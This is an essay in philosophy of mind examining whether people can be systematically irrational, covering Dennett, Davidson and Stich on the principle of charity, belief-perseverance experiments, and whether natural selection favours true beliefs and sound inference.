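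Dennett explains his view with the example of predicting a chess computer's moves. We could trace the electricity through its circuits, which he calls the physical stance. We could study its program and assume that it works as designed, which is the design stance. Or we could take the intentional stance, by working out the best move given the computer's goals and information, and expecting the computer to make it. Dennett calls anything we can predict in this last way an intentional system. He points out that we treat one another like this all the time. If someone asks a thousand American mathematicians what seven times five is, we can predict, without knowing anything about their brains, that more than nine hundred will say thirty-five.

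The prediction depends on assuming that mathematicians get easy sums right. Dennett argues that if we ascribed beliefs to someone without assuming that he drew the right conclusions from them, we could not rule out his doing "something utterly stupid", so we could predict nothing. When a person is imperfectly rational, our predictions become more cumbersome, and if we find enough faults we have to fall back on the design stance. Dennett's example is an asylum attendant who handles a patient by exploiting the patient's habit of doing the opposite of what anyone suggests.

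But people's errors are often regular enough to predict. Someone who knows the literature on the selection task can predict that most new participants will think they need to turn over E alone, or E and 4. This prediction about their beliefs is much more accurate than the prediction that they will reason correctly. Dennett himself predicts that a man who has learned to press the button under the longer of two pictures will press the wrong button if an illusion makes the shorter picture look longer. Dennett can say that this man acts rationally on a false belief, but he cannot say that of the people who choose the 4. Still, in both cases we predict what someone will do from a mistake we expect him to make.

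Dennett could reply that predictions about the selection task come from the design stance, since they rely on experience of how people happen to work. That may be right, but then the design stance includes talk of beliefs, and a psychologist can use it to give a coherent description of people who reason badly.

### Davidson's rational background

Davidson gives a different reason for charity in his 1985 essay "Incoherence and Irrationality". He thinks that the content of a belief depends partly on its connections with other beliefs, with desires and with the world. Suppose a woman believes it is about to rain. If this belief didn't tend to make her take an umbrella when she wanted to stay dry, and had no effect on what else she expected, it would be hard to see why we should call it a belief about rain. She can forget her umbrella today and still have the belief, but if most of these connections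 were missing, we would have no reason to ascribe this belief to her rather than some other. So we can make sense of irrationality only in someone who is rational for the most part.

Davidson also denies that a belief is irrational merely because it is wildly wrong. He tells how he once came home from work in Princeton and walked into the house next door by mistake. When his neighbour's wife offered him a drink, he thought she was being kind to him in his own house. He noticed that the furniture had moved and supposed that his wife had rearranged it. He realised where he was only when he saw that the stairs and fireplace had changed sides. He thinks he was irrational because, in explaining away one piece of evidence after another, he departed from his own standards. He believed that anyone who has to keep inventing strange explanations should consider a different hypothesis.

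Davidson holds that all thinkers share certain standards, including the basic principles of logic and the rule that one should believe the hypothesis best supported by all one's evidence. We could not ascribe thoughts to a creature that lacked these standards, so whether someone has them is not an empirical question. People can still violate the standards, but they are then violating standards they hold themselves.

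This is close to Cohen's view of competence but weaker in one important way, because Davidson admits that there is no definite list of basic principles and that he may have drawn the line in the wrong place. Even if the list includes a principle as elementary as "from *p* and *if p then q*, infer *q*", it need not include every rule in a statistics textbook. Regression to the mean is surely not on the list, since people had thoughts for thousands of years before anyone discovered it.

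### How much rationality do believers need?

The claim that believers must be rational can mean very different things. On the most demanding reading, a believer accepts every logical consequence of his beliefs and never contradicts himself. If that were required, nearly all the errors psychologists have reported would be impossible, including those that worry nobody. Tversky and Kahneman gave one group of people five seconds to estimate 8×7×6×5×4×3×2×1 and another group the same numbers in ascending order. Samuels and colleagues report median estimates of 2,250 and 512, respectively. A perfectly rational believer would have known the correct answer, 40,320, in either order.

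No human being could meet this standard. Checking a hundred logically independent beliefs for consistency by going through every combination of true and false would mean examining 2¹⁰⁰ cases, which would take a computer that checked a billion cases a second about 40 trillion years. We don't expect anyone to meet the standard, either. Stich's early critique of Dennett, now available as *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (Stich 2011), describes an imaginary engineer called Oscar who fails to prevent an explosion. Oscar's data logically implied an equation that any competent engineer would have recognised as a sign of danger, but seeing the implication required a theorem that a mathematician proved only six months after the accident. Oscar did not believe the equation, and nobody would blame him or doubt that he had beliefs about his data.

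Dennett agrees that any actual system will be imperfect, and says we still ascribe beliefs to a mouse after tricking it into a stupid one. In his more careful statements, he requires only that a believer's beliefs be true "in general, normally, more often than not". He and Davidson therefore hold a middle position, on which believers are mostly rational.

Nearly all the experimental results are compatible with this middle grade. A student who wrongly turns over the 4 also believes, correctly, that there are four cards, that they have two sides and that 4 is an even number. He has understood most of the instructions and can work out how to record his choice. The students who failed Wason's task could therefore all have been mostly rational. Even if the pessimistic claim about people's competence is true, they could still reason well about many kinds of problem. The middle grade rules out only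 the much more extreme claim that people reason badly about nearly everything, which the experiments do not suggest.

An experiment on discredited evidence is a harder test for Davidson, because it concerns the use of evidence, which he counts as basic. Lee Ross, Mark Lepper and their colleagues asked people to tell real suicide notes from fake ones and gave them false reports of how well they were doing. As Stich describes it, the experimenters then told the participants that the reports were false and showed them the instruction sheet that had assigned each of them to success, failure or average performance. Participants assigned to success still rated their ability far higher than the average group did, and those assigned to failure rated theirs lower. A charitable interpreter may say that a participant had meanwhile remembered other signs of his insight into people. But the assigned score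 had nothing to do with anyone's ability, so it should not have kept affecting how people rated themselves. Davidson can accept this as an error, provided the participants usually give up beliefs when they lose the evidence for them.

The philosopher Christopher Cherniak proposed a still weaker requirement in his 1986 book *Minimal Rationality*. He argued that because people have limited memory and time, a believer has to draw some, though not necessarily all, of the sound inferences that would help him get what he wants, and has to remove some of the inconsistencies in his beliefs some of the time. This excludes someone who never draws any conclusions. It is hard to imagine such a person taking part in an experiment, so minimal rationality is compatible with every result in the literature.

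Dennett had already objected to any standard of rationality between perfection and nothing. He asks us to imagine a population of poor chess players whose games average three illegal moves that neither side notices. We would say that they are playing ordinary chess and breaking its rules, not that they are playing a different game with an "Official Tolerance Rule" that permits three illegal moves. In the same way, he thinks, someone who refuses to accept a consequence of his own beliefs cannot appeal to a rule that excuses him.

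Dennett is right that the rules of chess do not change because people play it badly. But bad players are still playing chess, or we could not say that they break its rules. In the same way, a psychologist can judge people by a strict norm and still ascribe beliefs to those who fall short of it. Dennett replies that to predict what bad players actually do, we must stop talking about chess moves and talk about how they push pieces of wood around. But we can make useful predictions about a bad player in chess terms, such as that he will often leave his king in check.

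### Is it only a definition?

Stich's main objection to Dennett's argument is that it shifts between two meanings of "belief". If beliefs are by definition the states of a perfectly rational system, then no one can coherently be said to have irrational beliefs. But in the everyday sense of the word, we can coherently say that a man has miscalculated his bank balance. When a boy at a lemonade stand gives Stich two cents too little in change, Stich supposes that the boy is not yet good at sums, rather than that he is a cheat or thinks a quarter is worth 23 cents.

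Stich points out that even if Dennett were right about belief, it would follow only that people are rational *if* they have beliefs. People might still have no beliefs in Dennett's sense, and if such beliefs require the most demanding grade of rationality, the experiments would be good evidence that people have none.

A psychologist could agree to stop saying that her participants believe they should turn over the 4 and still keep her finding. She could say instead that they are in a state very like belief, which leads them to choose the 4 and defend the choice, and that they reached it by a bad route. Similarly, if a swimming teacher defined a swimmer as someone who never gets into difficulty in the water, it would be true by definition that no swimmer drowns, but nobody in the pool would be any safer. Dennett can hardly object to the psychologist's change of wording, since he says that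 it makes no difference to his predictions whether we call these states beliefs or "Intentional whatnots".

Dennett's best answer is that he wants to improve on the everyday notion of belief, which is messy and may be incoherent. He compares this to mathematicians replacing the vague idea of a mechanical procedure with an exact definition. Stich accepts that such replacements can be worthwhile but thinks we would lose too much by adopting this one. An astronaut might see an asteroid through the window but forget to allow for its gravity when he sets the controls. In Dennett's terms, we could not describe the astronaut's mistake or explain how he might learn to avoid it. The mathematicians' definition, by contrast, seems to cover the same procedures as the vague idea.

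Davidson's better reply is that an assumption can be necessary for applying a concept without being an arbitrary definition. In his 1970 essay "Mental Events" he compared ascribing beliefs with measuring length. We can assign lengths to rods only if "longer than" is transitive, meaning that if one rod is longer than a second and the second is longer than a third, the first is longer than the third. If our measurements violate this, we suspect that the ruler slipped or a rod expanded in the heat, and we keep assuming that "longer than" is transitive. Nobody thinks this makes measuring length just a matter of definition.

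The comparison shows that an assumption of this kind need not be trivial, but whether a given set of things satisfies it is an empirical question. Rods satisfy it. Football teams often don't, because one team may regularly beat a second, the second a third, and the third the first. We then conclude that no single scale of strength fits them.

Davidson has an example that raises the same question about people. Someone is offered a large house at $1,000 a month, a medium one at $800 and a small one at $600. He prefers the large house to the medium one and the medium to the small because the extra cost is slight each time, but he prefers the small to the large because the difference is considerable. When Davidson imagines telling him that this is irrational, the man answers that he would take the large house if all three were available, and that he does not accept Davidson's standards anyway.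 Davidson decides that it was a mistake to argue, because everyone already subscribes to the principles of decision theory, whether he knows it or not. But one could equally conclude that this man's preferences about houses do not fit on a single scale, as with the football teams. We would have to look at the rest of his choices to find out which is right.

Physicists can also talk about a rod's length while allowing for small errors in measurement, so the comparison supports the middle grade at most. The charge that believers are rational only by definition largely fails at that grade, because Davidson has given an independent reason for thinking that beliefs need a rational background. The charge succeeds against the claim that believers are perfectly rational, which is false of beliefs as we ordinarily understand them. Of the three claims, only that one is strong enough to rule out the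 experimental findings. The claim that believers are minimally rational may well be true simply because of what beliefs are, but this is no objection to it, and no psychologist has to deny it.

An experimenter therefore still has a reason to be charitable, and it is stronger when the apparent error is obvious. If nearly all her students had said that E is not a letter, she should have checked that the letter was printed correctly before publishing. Stich notes that Quine's warning was about obvious inconsistencies like this. Most people who try the selection task make the mistake, so it is not obvious, and it is weak evidence that anyone has misread the students. To show that they misunderstood the question, a critic has to say what they took it to mean and find some sign of that in what they said or did.

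## Stich's case against charity

Stich thinks psychologists have already found people whose mistakes no charitable reading can explain away, and in 1985 he gave three examples. In the first, people misjudged probabilities, for instance by rating a man more likely to be a Republican lawyer than a lawyer. In the second, some participants in Wason's masked task defended their choice after seeing the rule falsified. In the third, some participants in studies by Ross, Lepper and their colleagues kept a belief about themselves after learning that the evidence for it was fake. Stich argues that we can say what these people believed and also that they reasoned badly, so Dennett is wrong to call such descriptions incoherent.

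The selection task is a weaker example than Ross and Lepper's studies of fake evidence, because a critic can suggest that participants may have misread the question, for instance as being about a larger pack of cards. It is much harder to find a similar misreading in the fake evidence studies.

### Skill at judging suicide notes

Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975), in *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception*, ran two experiments of this kind, one with 60 high school girls and one with 144 university women. Bremner and Bremner (2023), in *The power of first impressions*, describe a version with 25 suicide notes on cards, in which an administrator told the women beforehand that the average score was about 16. The experimenters had randomly assigned each participant's score in advance. Changing Minds' *Belief Perseverance* lists the possible scores as 10, 17 and 24 out of 25.

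In the debriefing, the experimenters revealed the deception to each participant and showed her their instruction sheet. She then filled in a questionnaire, supposedly for another purpose, in which she estimated how well she had really done, predicted how she would do on similar tasks, and rated her ability at this task and related ones. Because the experimenters had assigned participants to groups at random, the groups should have given similar answers, but their answers still followed the false scores.

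In the second experiment, observers watched each participant receive her score and overheard the debriefing. Ross and colleagues found that the observers' impressions of her also persisted afterwards, so wounded or flattered pride cannot be the whole explanation.

It is hard to believe that the participants misunderstood the debriefing, because they had seen the sheet that assigned their scores. A participant might have taken a question about her real performance as a question about her official score, but she could hardly have misread the questions about future tasks and general ability in that way.

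Greenspan and Loftus (2021), in *What happens after debriefing?*, mention that people who have just learned that an experimenter deceived them may take the debriefing for another trick. A participant who thought so would have had a sensible reason to keep trusting her score. However, most of the effect disappeared among participants who received a longer debriefing that also explained how such impressions persist. This longer debriefing came from the same experimenters, so anyone who distrusted them had no obvious reason to believe it.

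### Daring and cautious firefighters

A later study provides better evidence about what participants understood. In *Perseverance of Social Theories*, Anderson, Lepper and Ross (1980) gave Stanford students descriptions of two firefighters, one successful and one not, with each man's answers to a test of risk-taking. Half the students read that the successful man had given the riskier answers, and half read that he had given the more cautious ones. The experimenters then told some of the students that both cases were fictitious and that the version they read had been chosen at random.

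All the students then anonymously estimated what percentage of successful firefighters' answers would be risky in general, and what percentage of unsuccessful firefighters' answers would be. The table shows the average difference between the two estimates in the second of two experiments, with ten students in each group. A positive number means the students thought risk-takers made better firefighters.

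| | Read that the daring man succeeded | Read that the cautious man succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Not debriefed | 54.0 | −57.4 |
| Debriefed after writing an explanation | 39.0 | −35.3 |
| Debriefed without writing an explanation | 39.5 | −14.0 |

If the debriefing had fully cancelled the evidence, the two columns would have been about equal in the lower rows. Instead it roughly halved the gap between them, and it removed only a third of the gap when students had first written down why daring or caution might help a firefighter. (The effect of writing an explanation was not statistically significant on this measure alone, but it was when the experimenters combined it with two others.)

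When Anderson and colleagues talked to the students afterwards, every student could describe the debriefing accurately and none said they doubted it. They accepted that the cases were invented but still thought the relationship was real. One student who had read about a successful risk-taker warned the experimenters that "it will be impossible to convince anybody that the true relationship is negative".

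A person can have a good reason for keeping a belief like this. Reading about a daring firefighter might make a student think of people trapped in a burning building, and that is relevant whether or not the firefighter exists. Anderson and colleagues accept that this sometimes makes perseverance reasonable. But students who read the other version thought just as readily of men who rushed in foolishly, and the two groups could not both be right. Each debriefed student knew that chance had decided which version he read, and therefore which explanation came to mind. He should have asked what explanation he would have thought of if he had read the other version.

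Later research supports the idea that explanations sustain discredited beliefs. *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation* cites studies in which the bias grew when people wrote a causal explanation of a claim and shrank when they wrote one for an alternative claim. But debriefing can work well. In the experiment described in *Unringing the bell*, 52% of participants came to believe in an event that had not happened, and only 6.8% still believed in it immediately after the debriefing.

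Dennett said that we cannot coherently describe someone as keeping a belief against strong evidence. Stich can refute him with a few clear cases, even if the error is neither universal nor incurable. Davidson's view is consistent with those cases, because he allows for such errors in people who are otherwise rational.

### Errors we can imagine making

Stich grants that Dennett's account explains why a blatant contradiction is good evidence of a bad translation, as Quine held, and that it fits much of what we say about the beliefs of people, animals and machines. Counterexamples alone would leave these facts unexplained. Stich admits that until recently Dennett's account was almost the only one available, but he now offers a replacement. He argues that when we ascribe beliefs to someone, we presuppose that he is similar to ourselves in relevant ways. On this view, we have no trouble saying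 what he believes unless he makes a mistake that we cannot imagine making ourselves.

This explains the cases that seemed to favour charity. Quine's linguist cannot imagine calmly agreeing to one plain contradiction after another, so she suspects that her translation is wrong. We expect a thousand mathematicians to say that seven times five is thirty-five because that is what we would say. We readily believe that the boy at the lemonade stand got his sum wrong because we have all made similar mistakes.

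The charity and similarity accounts differ about the selection task. By the rules of logic, a student who turned over only the K would be just as wrong as one who turned over only the 4, since both would have left out the two cards that matter. Yet we would be much quicker to suspect that the first student had misheard the instructions. Similarity explains this better than charity does, because most of us can feel tempted to turn over the 4, while hardly anyone is tempted by the K.

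They also differ about a creature that instantly sees every consequence of what it believes. On Dennett's account it should be the ideal subject for the intentional stance, but on Stich's it would be rather hard to understand, because much of our ordinary talk about wondering and working things out would not apply to it. As soon as it learned the rules of chess, it would know whether White can always force a win, and it could never believe the axioms of arithmetic while wondering whether a theorem was true.

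Stich thinks Davidson is closer to him than to Dennett, because Davidson also holds that a believer must have "a pattern of beliefs much like mine". But Davidson goes further and argues that most of anyone's beliefs must be true. He imagines an interpreter who knows everything. To understand us, this interpreter would have to share most of our beliefs, and since all its beliefs are true, most of ours must be true. Stich replies that the argument assumes its conclusion, because if understanding requires shared beliefs, the interpreter could understand us only if most of our beliefs were true.

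Stich's own account was only a sketch in 1985, and he said it needed much more detail. Any two minds are alike in some respects, so he has to say which similarities are relevant and how much similarity interpretation requires. Otherwise, someone can explain almost any successful interpretation by pointing to a similarity afterwards.

### A limit that depends on the interpreter

However, if Stich is right that we can ascribe beliefs only to minds fairly like our own, there is a limit on how irrational a believer could be, since someone who reasoned strangely enough would no longer count as having beliefs. In his 1990 book, *The Fragmentation of Reason*, Stich argued that this limit is parochial because it depends on what the interpreter happens to be like, and that we can learn little from it about how well or badly a mind could reason.

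In 1988, Stich had already introduced "cognitive states" as a general term for states that store information about the world. The term covers human beliefs and the belief-like states of animals, young children and any people whose thinking is very different from ours. A creature could have cognitive states even if we had no idea how to express any of them in English, just as a dog whistle can sound a note too high for us to hear. The creature could also revise those states by a terrible method. An interpreter more like the creature might find its beliefs easy to report, but the creature would reason just as badly.

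Even if there is a limit to how much irrationality we can describe in terms of beliefs, it doesn't guarantee that anybody reasons well. That limit might also vary between cultures. According to a review of Stich's collected papers in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the psychologist Richard Nisbett found large differences between East Asians and Westerners in perception, attention and memory. But these differences don't stop either group from understanding what the other believes, so the limit probably leaves room for quite large differences among human beings. The argument matters more for very different minds, and for philosophers who hoped to learn about reason in general from the conditions for interpreting a speaker.

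### Charity as a presumption

An experimenter still has to decide when to call an answer irrational, and similarity does not give her a procedure. Thagard and Nisbett (1983), in *Rationality and Charity*, made a more practical proposal. They distinguished five rules that people might mean by "charity", from the mildest to the strictest:

1. Do not assume in advance that people are irrational.
2. Do not give special preference to the interpretation that they are irrational.
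3. Do not judge people irrational unless you have evidence for an account of what they are doing when they break the norm.
4. Judge them irrational only if the evidence is overwhelming.
5. Never judge them irrational.

Thagard and Nisbett think the two mildest rules are too weak to be useful and the two strictest would stop psychologists from finding out how people reason. They recommend the middle rule, which makes rationality a presumption that an experimenter can overturn by discovering how people arrive at their answers.

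Thagard and Nisbett defend this partly by answering Quine. A linguist learns the words for "and" and "not" from many ordinary sentences. If her informants then accept one contradiction about religion, she can either revise a dictionary that has worked everywhere else or conclude that they are inconsistent on this subject. Thagard and Nisbett think the second choice can be at least as reasonable. One of their examples is the German philosopher Hegel, who wrote that a moving thing is both here and not here at the same moment, intending to challenge the principle that contradictions are false.

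Hegel is an awkward case for Davidson, who thought that nobody could believe a contradiction while recognising it as one, but not a decisive one. Thagard and Nisbett acknowledge that Hegel had his own complex notions of negation and contradiction, so Davidson could still look for another reading of the sentence. Hegel also had a theory that led him to say it, so he is a poor model for a student who has simply made a mistake.

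Their psychological examples are better. In one experiment, participants predicted an extremely high grade average for a student after learning only that he had a very good sense of humour. They did not think humour and grades were closely related, so the prediction did not fit their own beliefs. A plausible explanation is that they matched an extreme description with an extreme grade.

Under Thagard and Nisbett's rule, the firefighter study supports a charge of irrationality better than the selection task does. Anderson and colleagues proposed a process by which discredited beliefs survive and tested it by having some students write explanations, whereas psychologists have at least fifteen rival theories of the selection task. An experimenter may be quite sure that turning over the 4 is a mistake and still lack the agreed explanation that the rule seems to require. That requirement may be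 too strict, because we can often tell that a calculation is wrong before we know how the person went wrong.

The philosopher Elliott Sober had argued for a stronger presumption on grounds of simplicity. He thought that if most inferences are valid, the simplest theory is that people use valid rules and something occasionally interferes. Thagard and Nisbett reply that this theory is simple only if errors are rare and scattered. If a psychologist has to invent a new interference for every regular error, it is simpler to suppose that people use an imperfect rule.

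They accept that the case for charity is stronger for choices. A gambler who bets badly may want amusement more than money, and it is very hard to rule out every desire that would make his bet sensible. But they want independent evidence that he cares about amusement before they excuse his bet on that ground.

Thagard and Nisbett also argue that charity can be unkind. If we assume that other people reason perfectly, we are likely to blame their harmful decisions on selfishness or malice, when they may only have made a mistake. We would also have no reason to teach them statistics.

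### Does similarity bring charity back?

Dennett replied to Stich in a 1981 paper, "Making Sense of Ourselves". He said that by rationality he did not mean perfect consistency, or believing everything that follows from one's beliefs. He also thought that Stich's descriptions of error become unclear when we press for details. The boy at the lemonade stand may have a false belief about subtraction or about the coins in his hand, or he may have no settled belief about the sum. If nothing else the boy does supports one of these descriptions over the others, Dennett doubts that there is a fact about which is correct.

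This is reasonable to say about a single slip, but the students in the firefighter study answered questions about the same belief in three ways, and their answers agreed closely. They applied the belief to firefighters in general, to new trainees and to new questions about risk. Dennett ascribes beliefs on the basis of such patterns, and this one shows the students holding on to a belief without good evidence.

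Dennett also doubted that we can understand other people by imagining ourselves in their place. If he pretends to be a suspension bridge and asks what he will do in a high wind, his answer depends on what he knows about bridges. He thought that pretending to have someone else's beliefs likewise requires a theory of what people do with such beliefs, and for him that theory was the assumption that people are rational. But people are more like one another than like bridges, so someone who imagines facing Wason's four cards may choose the 4 herself. She can then predict that others will make this common mistake because she made it too, without any theory of how people reason.

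Delusions are harder for the similarity view to explain. A man may be certain that an impostor has replaced his wife and still do nothing to look for her. Few of us can imagine coming to that conclusion, but a doctor can report what the man believes. Lisa Bortolotti argued in *Delusions and Other Irrational Beliefs* (2009) that delusions really are beliefs. They conflict with a person's other beliefs, resist evidence and often fail to guide action, but so do many ordinary superstitions and prejudices. If she is right, a state can be irrational and still be a belief. Gibson reaches a related conclusion in *Freud, Modularity, and the Principle of Charity* (2010), which describes mental modules (parts of the mind that each do a particular job) that are too irrational for a principle of charity to fit.

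Stich could answer that the deluded man is like us in most other ways. He knows what a wife is, and he may be upset that his own is missing. This is plausible, but it means that the mind as a whole has to resemble ours, even if we can't imagine each error. Stich's view then looks much like Davidson's requirement of a rational background, at least if we are mostly rational ourselves.

Most interpreters think that they are mostly rational, so if they expect other people to be like them, they will expect others to be mostly rational too. When a participant gives a bizarre answer, they will check whether he understood the question, as a follower of Davidson would. Similarity therefore restores charity as a working assumption. It may even preserve a little of Dennett's view, because the errors we can imagine making tend to be those for which we can see some apparent reason. For example, it seems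 natural to check the 4 because the rule mentions even numbers.

But an interpreter's confidence in her own reasoning is an ordinary belief, and it may be false. Dennett's argument required rationality to be part of what it is to have beliefs, so that no experiment could show that believers are irrational. On Stich's account, an experimenter who tries the selection task and finds that she wrongly picked the 4 has learned that her own reasoning can fail, and she should expect the next person to make the same mistake.

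## Whether natural selection ensures true beliefs and sound inference

Even if people can have beliefs without reasoning well, evolution might have made sure that they do reason well. Dennett once asked whether we could take the intentional stance towards utterly strange creatures on another planet. He answered that we could, provided we had reason to think that natural selection had been at work there. He gave only hints about why selection should make creatures rational, and he conceded that the argument was vague. Stich worked these hints, and similar ones in other writers, into an explicit argument:

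1. True beliefs generally help an animal to cope with its surroundings better than false ones do, so natural selection favours ways of drawing inferences that generally yield true beliefs.
2. A way of drawing inferences that generally yields true beliefs is rational.
3. So natural selection favours rational ways of drawing inferences.

One argument holds that humans must reason rationally because they are the result of millions of years of natural selection. If so, a psychologist who reports widespread and systematic irrationality must have misinterpreted her results.

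Some pessimists drew the opposite lesson from evolution. Samuels and Stich quote the psychologists Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein, who wrote in 1976 that humans had never had the opportunity to evolve a mind that could deal with uncertainty conceptually.

A defender of human reason could protect the claim that people are rational by defining "rational" as "favoured by natural selection". Stich replies that this misses the point of the experiments. Psychologists want to know whether people break the rules of logic and probability, and nobody has claimed that people reason in ways that did not evolve.

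### Rats that give up a food after one illness

Stich's main evidence against the claim that selection favours true beliefs comes from experiments by the psychologist John Garcia and his colleagues. They gave rats food or water with a distinctive flavour and then made them ill with radiation. After a single episode, the rats strongly avoided that flavour. Other laboratories found the same effect when the radiation came up to 12 hours after the meal. The rats did not learn to avoid the cage where they had eaten, or food pellets of an unusual size. If they had eaten two things before falling ill, they were more likely to avoid the unfamiliar one than the one they had eaten last.

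A rat in this experiment behaves as though it believed that anything with that taste will make it very ill. In the laboratory this is false, because the radiation caused the illness. Stich suspects that it is usually false in the wild too, since rats presumably catch many of their illnesses from viruses and bacteria that do not come from distinctive food. He knew of no studies of what makes wild rats ill, but he says his argument does not depend on them. No biologist would be puzzled to learn that most of these aversions were mistaken, because a rat that avoids a harmless food can usually eat something else, but returning to a poisonous one may kill it.

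### What each mistake costs

Stich made the same point about food in general in his 1990 book. An animal that eats many kinds of food loses little by avoiding a safe one, but it runs a serious risk of illness or death if it believes a poisonous one is safe. McKay and Dennett quote the passage at length in *The Evolution of Misbelief* (2009).

Suppose that eating a poisonous food reduces an animal's fitness by 100 units and refusing a safe one reduces it by 1 unit. If the chance of poison is *p*, the expected loss is 100*p* from eating and 1 − *p* from refusing. Refusing is better when 100*p* is greater than 1 − *p*, which is when *p* is above 1/101, or just under 1%.

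Suppose that 5 of every 100 unfamiliar foods are poisonous and that the animal cannot tell which. It loses 500 units if it eats all 100 and 95 if it refuses them all. So the best policy is to treat every unfamiliar food as poisonous, although this is wrong 95% of the time. Treating them all as safe would be right 95% of the time, but the animal would lose more than five times as much.

The example separates two kinds of reliability, which Nanay takes from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith. Cartesian reliability is how often a creature is right when it forms a certain belief. Jamesian reliability is how often it forms the belief when the belief would be true. An animal that takes every unfamiliar food to be poisonous has perfect Jamesian reliability about poison, since it never misses a poisonous food, but its Cartesian reliability is only 5%. Stich's version of the argument assumes that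 selection favours a high ratio of true beliefs to false ones, which is Cartesian reliability. But a creature could have an excellent ratio by believing almost nothing. *Hypotheses that attribute false beliefs* (*Mind & Language*, 2020) makes the related argument that creatures which take risks in forming beliefs can be fitter than creatures which take none.

Stich also describes a case of bad luck, in which a man called Harry correctly believes that his flight leaves at 7:45, catches it, and dies when it crashes. If he had wrongly believed that it left an hour later, he would have survived. Stich agrees that such cases do not count against the claim that true beliefs are generally useful, because selection works on what happens regularly. But poisonous food and stronger rivals are regular dangers, so the cases involving them are not just bad luck. In 1987 Dennett himself wrote that an animal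 may do better if it believes that it cannot beat some opponents that it could in fact beat.

### Accurate beliefs and cautious actions

A good reply is that the animal need not believe the food is poisonous. It could believe, correctly, that there is a 5% chance of poison, and refuse because the risk isn't worth taking. Refusing is also the right choice under decision theory. McKay and Dennett compare this with looking before we cross a road. We look even when we are almost sure no car is coming, and if we had to bet our lives on it, we might well bet that the road was clear. We look because a car *might* be coming, and that belief is true even when the road is empty.

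The same reply applies to many other supposed examples of useful error. A commenter on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports (2019) mentions the philosopher Christopher Peacocke's example of a prey animal that survives because it sees a predator 30 feet away as only 20 feet away, and so runs sooner. But an animal that judged the distance correctly and ran at 30 feet would survive equally well. The psychologists Martie Haselton and David Buss proposed that men evolved to overestimate women's sexual interest because missing a chance to reproduce reduced their reproductive success more than a fruitless courtship did. McKay and Dennett point out that men might instead judge women's interest accurately and be willing to try when the odds are poor. Similarly, people hesitate to touch clean objects that look disgusting, without believing they are contaminated.

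An accurate belief has an advantage over a useful error when circumstances change. Suppose that a famine makes refusing a safe food ten times as harmful. The animal should then refuse a food only if the chance of poison is above 1/11, or about 9%, so it should eat the foods that carry a 5% risk. An animal convinced that these foods are poisonous will go hungry. An animal that knows the risk can become less cautious as it gets hungrier, and can use the same information to decide what to store or feed to its young.

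A constant error may also stop mattering because people learn to correct for it. Someone who sets his watch ten minutes fast soon learns to subtract ten minutes, and people who wear distorting lenses make serious mistakes at first but adjust within a few days.

So we should expect selection to favour accurate probabilities when the consequences of error vary or when several decisions depend on the same information. If the consequences hardly vary and only one decision depends on the information, a fixed aversion works equally well and presumably requires a simpler brain. Garcia's rats may have evolved under such conditions. As Stich acknowledges, their aversion may not be a belief, in which case they are not an example of selection for false beliefs. But the argument from natural selection depends on a much stronger claim, that selection regularly produces ways of reasoning that yield true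 beliefs. An animal that survives with an aversion that represents no probability does not support that claim.

### Toads, beetles and remedies

Stich also denies that a way of drawing inferences is rational just because it generally yields true beliefs. He uses an example from the biologist John Alcock, who described a species of toad that learns from one bad experience to avoid a noxious millipede. If someone rolls small metal pellets past the same toad, it eats them one after another until it is so full that it can hardly jump. Its rule seems to be that small moving things are good to eat unless they have tasted bad. This rule works well where the toad normally lives, because small moving things there are mostly insects. The pellets have hardly any taste, so the toad never learns to avoid them.

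Shermer's *Perception Deception* describes a similar mistake by the males of an Australian jewel beetle. The females are large, brown, shiny and dimpled, like a certain kind of discarded beer bottle. Males try to mate with the bottles until ants kill them or they die of heat or starvation.

What would count as rational for a toad is unclear, and Stich has some sympathy with people who refuse to say. But humans also use rules outside the conditions in which those rules work. Nisbett and Ross thought that people often expect a cause to resemble its effect, for example by expecting great events to have great causes. Nisbett and Ross used this to explain two remedies that the anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard reported among the Azande of central Africa. The Azande treated ringworm with fowl droppings, which look like ringworm, and epilepsy with the burnt skull of a red bush monkey, an animal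 whose jerky movements resemble a seizure.

Nisbett and Ross were interpreting another man's reports and may have been wrong about how the Azande found these remedies, but the general point does not depend on that example. Stich allows that judging causes by resemblance may have worked well enough for hunter-gatherers, but it is still a bad way to investigate cancer or the failure of a nuclear reactor. Kahneman and Tversky make a similar point about judging probability by resemblance. They grant that an outcome that fits the evidence well is often more likely, but the rule misleads people when the outcome is rare or the evidence is unreliable.

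Someone might answer that we should judge a rule only by its accuracy in its proper domain, the cases it evolved to handle, and that the toad's rule is accurate there. Stich is unsure whether even success in its natural setting is enough to make a rule rational. But if we accept this standard, the argument from natural selection no longer conflicts with the experiments. People could be rational in this sense and still reason badly about medical tests, because their ancestors had no such tests. It would then matter a great deal how many present problems resemble the ones our ancestors faced, and Stich thinks the two differ vastly.

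The philosopher Richard Feldman thinks some of Stich's criticisms fail because they depend on unsupported interpretations of psychological experiments. This is a reasonable worry, since someone who believes that evolution made people rational will not accept Stich's description of everyday inferences as mistakes. But Feldman also rejects the argument that evolution made people rational because, like Stich, he thinks selection need not favour reliable ways of forming beliefs. He adds that even if rational methods would be an advantage, it does not follow that we have them.

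### Why an advantage may never evolve

Stich raised a similar doubt in 1990, arguing that selection need not produce the best possible design. McKay and Dennett agree and describe several obstacles. A useful trait cannot spread unless the right mutation happens to occur. Further improvement may bring too little benefit to make up for its drawbacks. And sometimes an animal's descendants could reach a better design only through intermediate stages that would leave them worse off, so selection will remove the intermediates before the better design appears. The human eye works very well, but its retina is inside out, which would be a poor design for a camera.

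These obstacles also apply to reasoning. Since no brain could check all its beliefs for consistency, selection could at most have favoured methods that need little computation and catch some inconsistencies. Such a method may make regular mistakes even if it is better than competing methods.

The philosopher Ruth Millikan argues that a trait can have a function it rarely performs. The function of sperm is to fertilise an egg, yet hardly any individual sperm does so. Sperm have this function because the few that succeeded in the past explain why animals still produce them. Similarly, a way of drawing inferences might have the function of producing true beliefs even if it seldom produced any, so long as its rare successes were valuable enough. So we cannot infer how often people reason correctly from the fact that reasoning evolved to find the truth.

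### False beliefs that might be useful in themselves

McKay and Dennett asked whether any false beliefs are themselves adaptations. Their article lists Dennett's own work from 1971 and 1987 among the sources of the assumption that evolution designed people to form true beliefs. To pass their strict test, a false belief had to help the people who held it. A false belief can fail this test even if selection favours the biased way of forming beliefs that produced it. Similarly, a smoke detector that sometimes goes off for no reason is better than one that misses fires, but each false alarm is still a nuisance.

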